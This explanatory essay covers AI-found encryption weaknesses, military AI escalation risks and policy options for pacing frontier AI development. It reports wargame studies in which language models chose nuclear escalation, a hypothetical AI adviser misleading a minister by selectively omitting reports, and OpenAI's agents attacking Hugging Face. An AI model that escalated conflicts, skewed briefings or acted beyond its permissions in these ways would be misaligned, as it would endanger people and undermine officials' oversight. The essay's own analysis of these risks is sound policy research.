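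The switch will come too late to protect some secrets. Spies are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, according to a US National Security Agency (NSA) notice reprinted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Withholding the discovery gives organisations time to protect their future messages, but it only delays the reading of those already copied.

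That notice appeared on 2 December, three days before the companies identified themselves. It told operators of the most sensitive US government systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, and described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true if the weaknesses take years to become dangerous and the switch takes just as long. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and also saw no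 immediate threat. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia called for a faster switch, as did eight large technology companies.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, points out that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected methods or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken them somewhat. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common methods. The Financial Times reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

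Secrecy allowed rumours to spread, including claims that banks would be vulnerable within days. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the companies did not reveal whether the weaknesses affect it. On 5 December, Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. These movements suggest that a vague warning can unsettle a market before anyone has carried out an attack, though they are not a sign of wider financial trouble. A similar rumour about a bank could start a run.

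Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described attacks that Mythos had helped to find on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method, and on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers without putting anyone at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing and adopting new ones. He thought this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that such codes depend on.

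The December weaknesses may not stay secret for long. Two companies found them separately within months, so a third might too, and it might not warn anybody. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this possibility to argue against restricting such research, since restrictions would slow honest researchers without stopping hostile ones. This is a good argument for letting defenders look for weaknesses, but not for releasing a model that can find them. The companies say they are strengthening their models' safeguards to prevent attackers from using them this way. A small bank or a water company will probably take longer than these companies to change its cryptography, and how long it has depends partly on what the next developer of such a model does with it.

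## How could a military AI race make war more likely?

A military AI race could make war more likely in two ways. Armed forces might rely on AI in a crisis before they know how it behaves in one, or a state might attack because it fears what its rival's AI will soon be able to do.

Armies already use AI to choose targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces find targets in images and other data. With it, 20 people in one army corps matched a targeting team that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, it reportedly gave American commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days.

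Nuclear weapons are under tighter control. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over their use, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. But AI can still influence the warnings and options that reach those people. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the tech world has paid more attention to imaginary disasters than to a real scare between the United States and China, both nuclear powers. Investigators have had decades to study older cases, which show how such scares can develop.

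### Less time to decide

Suppose a nuclear missile takes 30 minutes to reach its target. The country under attack needs 10 minutes to detect and check the launch, 3 to brief the president and 5 to carry out an order to retaliate, leaving the president 12 minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and checking to 4 minutes, the president has 18. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they check and present information.

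But the rival gets faster too. Suppose the rival used to need six hours to find and destroy a mobile missile launcher, and AI cuts this to 20 minutes. The launcher's owner once had hours to find out whether a suspicious aircraft was a spy plane or the start of an attack. Now it has 20 minutes to move the launcher, fire it or risk losing it. Both sides can therefore end up with less time to think, even though each bought AI to gain time.

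A person can still intervene when a warning first arrives. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. If the system had sent its warnings straight to the leadership, Petrov could not have assessed this one first. The leader could still wait for a warhead to land before retaliating, but only if enough of the country's own missiles would survive.

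### Trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine more than its record justifies. It is particularly dangerous when that record comes from calmer times.

Suppose an AI warning system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In peacetime, when the chance of an attack on a given day is perhaps 1 in 100,000, an alarm is about 99% likely to be false. In a crisis, when the chance is 1 in 100, an alarm would be about 91% likely to be true at the same false-alarm rate. But in a crisis submarines leave port, aircraft fly unusual routes and each side jams the other's radar. If these unfamiliar patterns raise the false-alarm rate to one day in 20, an alarm is only about 17% likely to be true, and an officer who trusts the system's peacetime record will be far too confident that the attack is real.

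Rushed deployment makes this mistake more likely, because peacetime data is the quickest to collect. Taking more time would only partly help, since nobody has data from a nuclear war.

People can also trust a machine too little. In July 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

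Training may help with both problems. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. Each cadet answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were better at judging the algorithm's advice than 702 similar members of the public in nine countries. But they were volunteers who typically spent 12 minutes on a survey, and they were not in combat. Earlier research also found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, so they may check better systems less carefully.

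An officer who doubts an AI's advice can ask for evidence from a second sensor, but this works only if that sensor does not feed the same AI model.

### Machines that react to machines

Automated systems on opposite sides can amplify each other's reactions, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. Suppose two navies use software that recommends keeping their own ships 10% readier for battle than the other side's. Each recommendation looks cautious, but after 20 responses readiness is nearly seven times its original level. Diplomats would have almost three weeks to notice if each response took a day, but only 20 minutes if each took a minute. There is also no equivalent of an exchange operator who could halt both navies.

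An officer could break the loop by refusing to approve an increase, or the two governments could phone each other. But the officer is less likely to refuse after seeing only the latest 10% increase, which looks harmless, and not the whole sequence. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could already speed up such spirals and flood leaders with more information than they can absorb.

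### Hidden nuclear forces

A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to hit back afterwards, so nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and on trucks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts worry advanced AI could find these missiles.

An attacker would have to find nearly all of a country's nuclear-armed submarines. If it has a 90% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying all ten is only about 35%, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even very advanced AI will change this. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that an attacker could never test such a complex strike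 in the real world, and that the defender could respond with decoys and random movements.

A state may act on its fears even if Fearon is right. If its generals believe the rival can find their missiles, they may want to fire them at the first warning or automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

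Automation can also make a threat more believable. A rival may doubt that a president would order a strike if retaliation could destroy the president's own country. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and their earlier experiments suggest that automated threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. But having less control also makes it harder for people to stop a mistake.

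Leaders have to deal with this problem long before a crisis. If they have more decoys and better hiding places, they can wait before responding to a warning.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in crises by having them play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. They ran the game ten times with each of five models, all now obsolete, in each of three opening situations.

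None of the models significantly calmed things down over the 14 days, even when the game began without a conflict. In some runs, the hostility score rose by more than 50% in a single day. The scale gave −2 for a peaceful step and 60 for a nuclear attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training once justified a strike with "We have it! Let's use it" and used nuclear weapons about 7% of the time.

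In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, each leader predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. Both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

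At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 on Payne's 1,000-point scale, which is nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack. The scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

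All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by randomly making some actions more severe than the player had chosen. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning. In the other, it had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign, although it described its strikes as limited to military targets.

The rules probably explain much of the aggression. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. Escalating was therefore often a good strategy. Real leaders do not gain land whenever they outdo an opponent's threat, and they expect a nuclear attack to bring retaliation.

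Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made the incentive even stronger. Nine models advised a country on whether to launch nuclear weapons when doing so would guarantee victory and the opponent could not strike back. Five of them recommended launching in most runs under every condition. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. The English figure rose to 93% when the model was also told to reason in English, and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. An army that tested a model only in English could therefore be badly wrong about how it behaves in another language.

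For their benchmark, Jensen and colleagues put 151 scenarios written by international relations experts to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. The models had no game to win. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

The researchers asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or attacks in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear strategies rather than bias.

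| | What the models had to do | How often they chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivera and colleagues** | Run a country for 14 days | At most about 0.2% of actions, with safety training |
| **Payne** | Win territory by escalating further than the opponent | In 95% of games, by at least one side |
| **Touchent** | Decide whether to launch when launching guarantees victory | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model, situation and language |
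| **Jensen and colleagues** | Answer a multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |

These measures are not directly comparable, but the large differences suggest that the rules can matter as much as the model. Nuclear threats were much more common than nuclear use in the benchmark, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

### From a game to a briefing

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. An official is more likely to ask a model to summarise intelligence or compare three plans, and can reject the answer, ask for more information or wait. The models in the benchmark had none of these options. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option in a small follow-up, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A military model would also have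 its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make it more aggressive or less.

War games may also miss some of the danger, because an AI adviser can mislead an official by leaving things out, which is harder to notice than a player's nuclear strike. Suppose a model reads 500 reports, of which 20 describe a rival's preparations for war and 480 describe normal activity. If it gives a minister seven of the 20 and only three of the 480, the minister gets an alarming picture even though all ten reports are true.

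Inconsistent advice is also a problem because an official who wants a particular answer can keep asking until the model gives it. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time and its answers are independent, asking five times gives a 67% chance of at least one such recommendation.

It is unclear whether models are more aggressive than the people they would advise. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, but they cite an earlier US-China wargame without nuclear options in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it uses crisis exercises designed to train people and gives models the same briefings and choices as people.

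### The security dilemma

A state might also go to war over AI that its rival has not finished building. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose one country builds a data centre to improve its missile defences. Its rival cannot tell whether the computers are for defence, planning an attack or running chatbots, so it builds a bigger data centre. The first country takes this as a sign of hostility and expands its own. Both have now spent heavily without feeling safer, even though neither wanted to attack.

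AI makes the dilemma worse because a model's skill at planning a war is hard to measure and, unlike bombers on a runway, can't be photographed by satellite. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states might therefore disagree about which is stronger, and go to war because each expects to win.

### When would fear justify an attack?

Suppose a state expects to lose 100 units of security if its rival wins the AI race, but only 30 if it attacks now to prevent that. If it thinks the rival has a 40% chance of winning, its expected loss from waiting is 40, so it attacks. It would do the same at any chance above 30%. If trusted information lowers its estimate to 10%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 10 and the state no longer has this reason to attack, even though the rival's computers haven't changed.

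Information can also have the opposite effect if the truth is more alarming than a rival had assumed. A state that guessed 10% and then learned from reliable inspectors that the true figure was 40% would gain a motive it did not have before.

An attack may also fail or lead to a larger war. The threshold is the expected loss from attacking divided by the loss the attack is expected to prevent. That prevented loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that the attack works. In two rows of the table, the attack has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would cause a loss of 1,000, which adds 50 to the expected loss from attacking.

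| | Cost of attacking | Chance that it works | Attacks if a rival victory seems more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliable attack** | 30 | 100% | 30% |
| **Unreliable attack** | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| **Reliable attack, risk of nuclear war** | 80 | 100% | 80% |
| **Unreliable attack, risk of nuclear war** | 80 | 50% | Never |
| **Cheap sabotage** | 5 | 50% | 10% |

Nuclear weapons give a leader a strong reason not to attack only if that leader thinks defeat would be bearable. If the leader rates the harm of losing the AI race at 1,000 instead of 100, the reliable attack that risks nuclear war becomes worthwhile at 8%.

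### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this kind of fear could help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state would not try to dominate the world through superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project by secret sabotage, cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bombing.

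The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. The three authors deny calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say MAIM may soon exist between the major powers anyway, and suggest ways to make it stable.

MAIM works best if a state loses little by sabotaging a rival. In the example above, a state would turn to sabotage as soon as it thought its rival had more than a 10% chance of winning, which should discourage the rival from trying. But a state with such a low threshold might also sabotage an innocent project, and the victim might retaliate.

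In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that threats to attack rival AI projects could lead to military escalation. If the projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Better computer security, though desirable for other reasons, would then make a war over AI more likely to begin with missiles.

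Sabotage must also be well timed. A rival might not notice a dangerous project inside a company until too late, and destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the essays by Kreps and colleagues, points out that victims may struggle to identify who carried out a covert attack, which makes it harder to deter sabotage by threatening punishment. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

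### Would anyone really attack?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, warn that if the United States races to build superintelligence, it could lose to China, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. They see good reasons to doubt that either country would attack the other's AI projects. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over work that looks harmless.

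But leaders might change their minds if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would also make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war, even if nobody attacked a data centre.

The same authors doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They argue that most talk of such a race comes from the United States, much of it from technology companies with an interest in the outcome. The US government has also relaxed some of its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. China officially aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a country can lead in factory robots and medical software without trying to build superintelligence. If the authors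 are right, American leaders could start the race by preparing for it.

### Slow armies and better information

Maven's use in Iran shows that some military AI systems are already in service, but sceptics can point out that armies adopt new technology slowly. Most AI systems that advise commanders are still in research and development, according to Kahn and colleagues. An army has to buy a system, connect it to old equipment and train people to use it, and it may discover faults in the process. In his orders at the Department of War, however, Pete Hegseth treats testing itself as an obstacle. Armed forces are using AI more and more, and in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

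Better information can also calm a crisis by correcting exaggerated fears, such as those Americans had about Soviet missiles before 1961. AI that examined satellite images every hour could show that a rival's launchers had not left their garages. It might also have recognised that sunlight caused the false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983.

In her essay in the collection, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to artificial general intelligence, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because rivals who hurry neglect safety and security. But Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, and a state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide its best work.

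A state can take some precautions alone, but it cannot make the other side take them. It can require evidence from two independent sensors before anyone wakes the president, and it can hide its missiles well enough to survive a mistake.

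## Why might companies and single countries be unable to fix this?

A company that deploys AI carefully cannot make its rivals do the same, and a country's laws have little effect on models built abroad. But a handful of American companies build the most capable models, so the United States could prevent much of the harm by itself. So far it has relied mainly on voluntary promises, so it is hard to tell whether a determined national effort would fail.

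### Can a company slow down alone?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI does most of the research. They did not specify the tools. In November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means".

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. The signatories included several chief scientists. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording, Axios reports.

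Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who signed, wrote that developers have to coordinate because none will stop alone. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that binds everyone at once and makes a slowdown verifiable.

A rule that binds every developer can reduce risk more than one developer's caution. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is then about 9.6% per year. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, this falls only to 7.8%, but if a rule makes all five halve their risk, it falls to 4.9%. A developer that acts alone also bears the whole cost of its caution.

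The claim that no company can slow down alone is not literally true, though. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

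Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for less than a month, rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted differently to a six-month delay.

### Amodei's five principles

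Amodei wants Congress to impose such precautions on every frontier developer, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe his five principles for a law:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or to use one in-house, and would disclose serious incidents.
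2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or in-house use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do at some banks.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much stronger model would have to wait before it could help to build the next one.
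5. **Pacing.** Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei adds that states should usually be free to set stricter rules, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

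He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the speed limit. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which its newest model can do safety research but cannot help make future models more capable. If a company finishes a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves 76 days in which the newest model can help make future models more capable. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none because a newer model has already replaced it.

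The Straits Times sees the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei calls it an experiment and says it may grow. Either way, he recommends that everyone wait at least four times as long as his company has agreed to on its own, which fits his argument that voluntary caution will fall short.

### The antitrust problem

Developers could in principle agree on a slowdown without waiting for Congress. The sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so on 3 September they asked developers to do this. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common pacing framework that the developers would negotiate and independent third parties could verify.

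Such an agreement might be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. AI developers who agreed to postpone better models would leave their customers with worse ones, even if their motive was safety. American courts have been wary of safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

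Public support for a slowdown has already led to a lawsuit. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it within hours, according to Parekh. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers may well lose, because executives who express the same opinion in public have not necessarily agreed on anything. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to stop executives from meeting.

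Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this. Its *AI & Antitrust* reports that most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for a shared test of hacking ability, but it would help less with an agreement on release dates, which looks much more like the bakers' promise. A law avoids the problem because companies that all obey the same rule have not made a deal with one another.

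### What the United States can compel

The US government has already shown that it can hold back a frontier model, but it did so with rules designed for exports.

| | Binding on companies? | Can it hold a model back before it does harm? |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal testing before release** | No | No |
| **White House Accord** | No | No |
| **State lawsuits** | Yes, if the state wins | Only if a court steps in early |
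| **Export controls** | Yes | Yes |
| **Amodei's proposed law** | Yes, if Congress passes it | Yes, including in-house use |

Under an executive order of 2 June, companies may submit a model for federal testing up to 30 days before its release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The administration had not published the terms by September, when a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged it to do so.

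A government can make tests compulsory and still be unable to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the center missed its deadline, so an understaffed center would do little to delay releases.

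President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and report to an independent committee of its board. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but a company that breaks them faces embarrassment and no legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

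Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. California's separate suit concerns the Hugging Face attack. A court can make a company pay and change its practices, and the threat of a lawsuit may make other developers more careful. But a case usually begins after someone has been harmed and can take years, during which a company may release several more models.

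Export controls work faster. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks over the summer to comply with them. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Nolan also reports that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so developers could not easily tell in advance what would be allowed. Officials could use the same power to hold back a safe model because its maker had annoyed the White House.

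A federal AI law would need a willing president or a two-thirds majority in each house of Congress to override a veto. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to act on AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto anything they passed. The White House has also proposed a policy framework that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An international agreement would not remove these domestic obstacles, and a government unwilling to restrain its own companies is unlikely to sign a treaty that requires it to.

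### Rivals, borders and downloads

Even a strict American law might fail if foreign developers overtook American ones. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Suppose they are nine months ahead, and developers in both countries need six months to build each generation of models. A 75-day wait might lengthen this to eight and a half months in the United States. If Chinese developers kept their six-month pace, they would catch up in about two and a half years. If American developers paused completely, Chinese developers would catch up in nine months.

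China might slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or distil (distilling means training a model on a stronger model's answers). If this slowed Chinese developers by half as much as the law slowed American ones, China would take about five years to catch up instead of two and a half. Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

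Companies might also move their work to a country with looser rules. A frontier developer cannot easily move its data centres, and a US law can still apply to an American company when it rents computers abroad. But new companies could choose to start elsewhere.

Attackers can also harm a country from abroad. If Britain required a year of tests for every model sold there, a criminal in another country could still attack a British bank with an untested model. A stricter British law might even make the bank more vulnerable if it kept the bank from using the newest defensive tools.

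Open-weight models make borders matter even less, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). That was a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap may have narrowed since.

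These delays are long enough to be useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 software flaws, a three-month head start would let defenders repair about 900. If the developer first spent a few weeks using its model privately to find flaws, defenders might repair all 1,000. But the head start is temporary, and it would shrink if open-weight developers caught up. An American law could keep Ergo's successor off the internet, but keeping Kimi's successor off would require action by China.

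### The case for acting at home

The strongest reason to begin with domestic law is that so few companies develop the most advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, few enough for government employees to test every model themselves. These companies are usually the first to reach a dangerous new ability, so a rule that binds them applies while nobody yet knows how to deal with that ability. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* adds that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise on weapons that no company can match.

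Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. The simplest of their four options is a temporary pause in making models more capable. The next would require companies to devote perhaps 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for private work on better models. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research, a far longer wait than Amodei's. The most ambitious is a cap on the risk each company may create, for example a 1% chance per month of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, which would add up to about 11% over a year. They admit that estimates of such a risk are subjective, so a bad government could abuse the cap. All four options would need tests and auditors, but none would need other countries to agree.

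Large markets can also influence what companies do elsewhere. Companies often follow the European Union's rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. AI fits this pattern well. If the EU demanded a safety test that cost $20 million, a developer with $5 billion of European sales would pay for it, and customers in Canada would get the tested model too. In 2023 Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict, but the company stayed. The effect is weaker when a company uses a model in-house instead of selling it, or releases it for free from a country outside the EU's reach.

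Sacks objects to the leading companies' proposals from the opposite side. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves. If compliance costs $100 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in sales can easily pay, but a newcomer with $80 million in sales cannot. Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Sacks was much happier with the accord, which the companies could start to follow at once. A treaty might take years to negotiate, and by then the models it described would be obsolete.

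Exempting companies far from the frontier partly answers this objection, but a newcomer would start to face the costs just as it became a serious rival. Large developers can capture voluntary arrangements too. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies warned that sharing a confidential testing framework only with the largest developers could favour them. A published law with an independent regulator would at least let small companies see the rules and complain about them.

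### Do safety rules lose the race?

Some politicians and companies go further than Sacks and argue that a country must drop safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a plan for national security. The belief makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, rules slow innovation, and winning the race this way makes the country safer.

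Abiri disputes all three assumptions. The measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained by giving up safeguards may soon disappear. Studies of environmental rules have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and some rules encouraged companies to invent cleaner products. As for security, powerful models spread to a country's enemies, who can use them for propaganda and hacking and perhaps eventually for biological weapons. Each government that abandons its safeguards also gives the others an excuse to do the same.

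The comparison with environmental rules works for some AI laws but not for others. A carmaker can meet a pollution limit with a better engine, but no technical improvement can shorten a mandatory 90-day wait. Abiri's argument is more persuasive about tests, incident reports and liability than about rules that impose delays. AI that speeds up AI research might also turn a short lead into a long one, which would make speed more valuable than it was when Abiri wrote.

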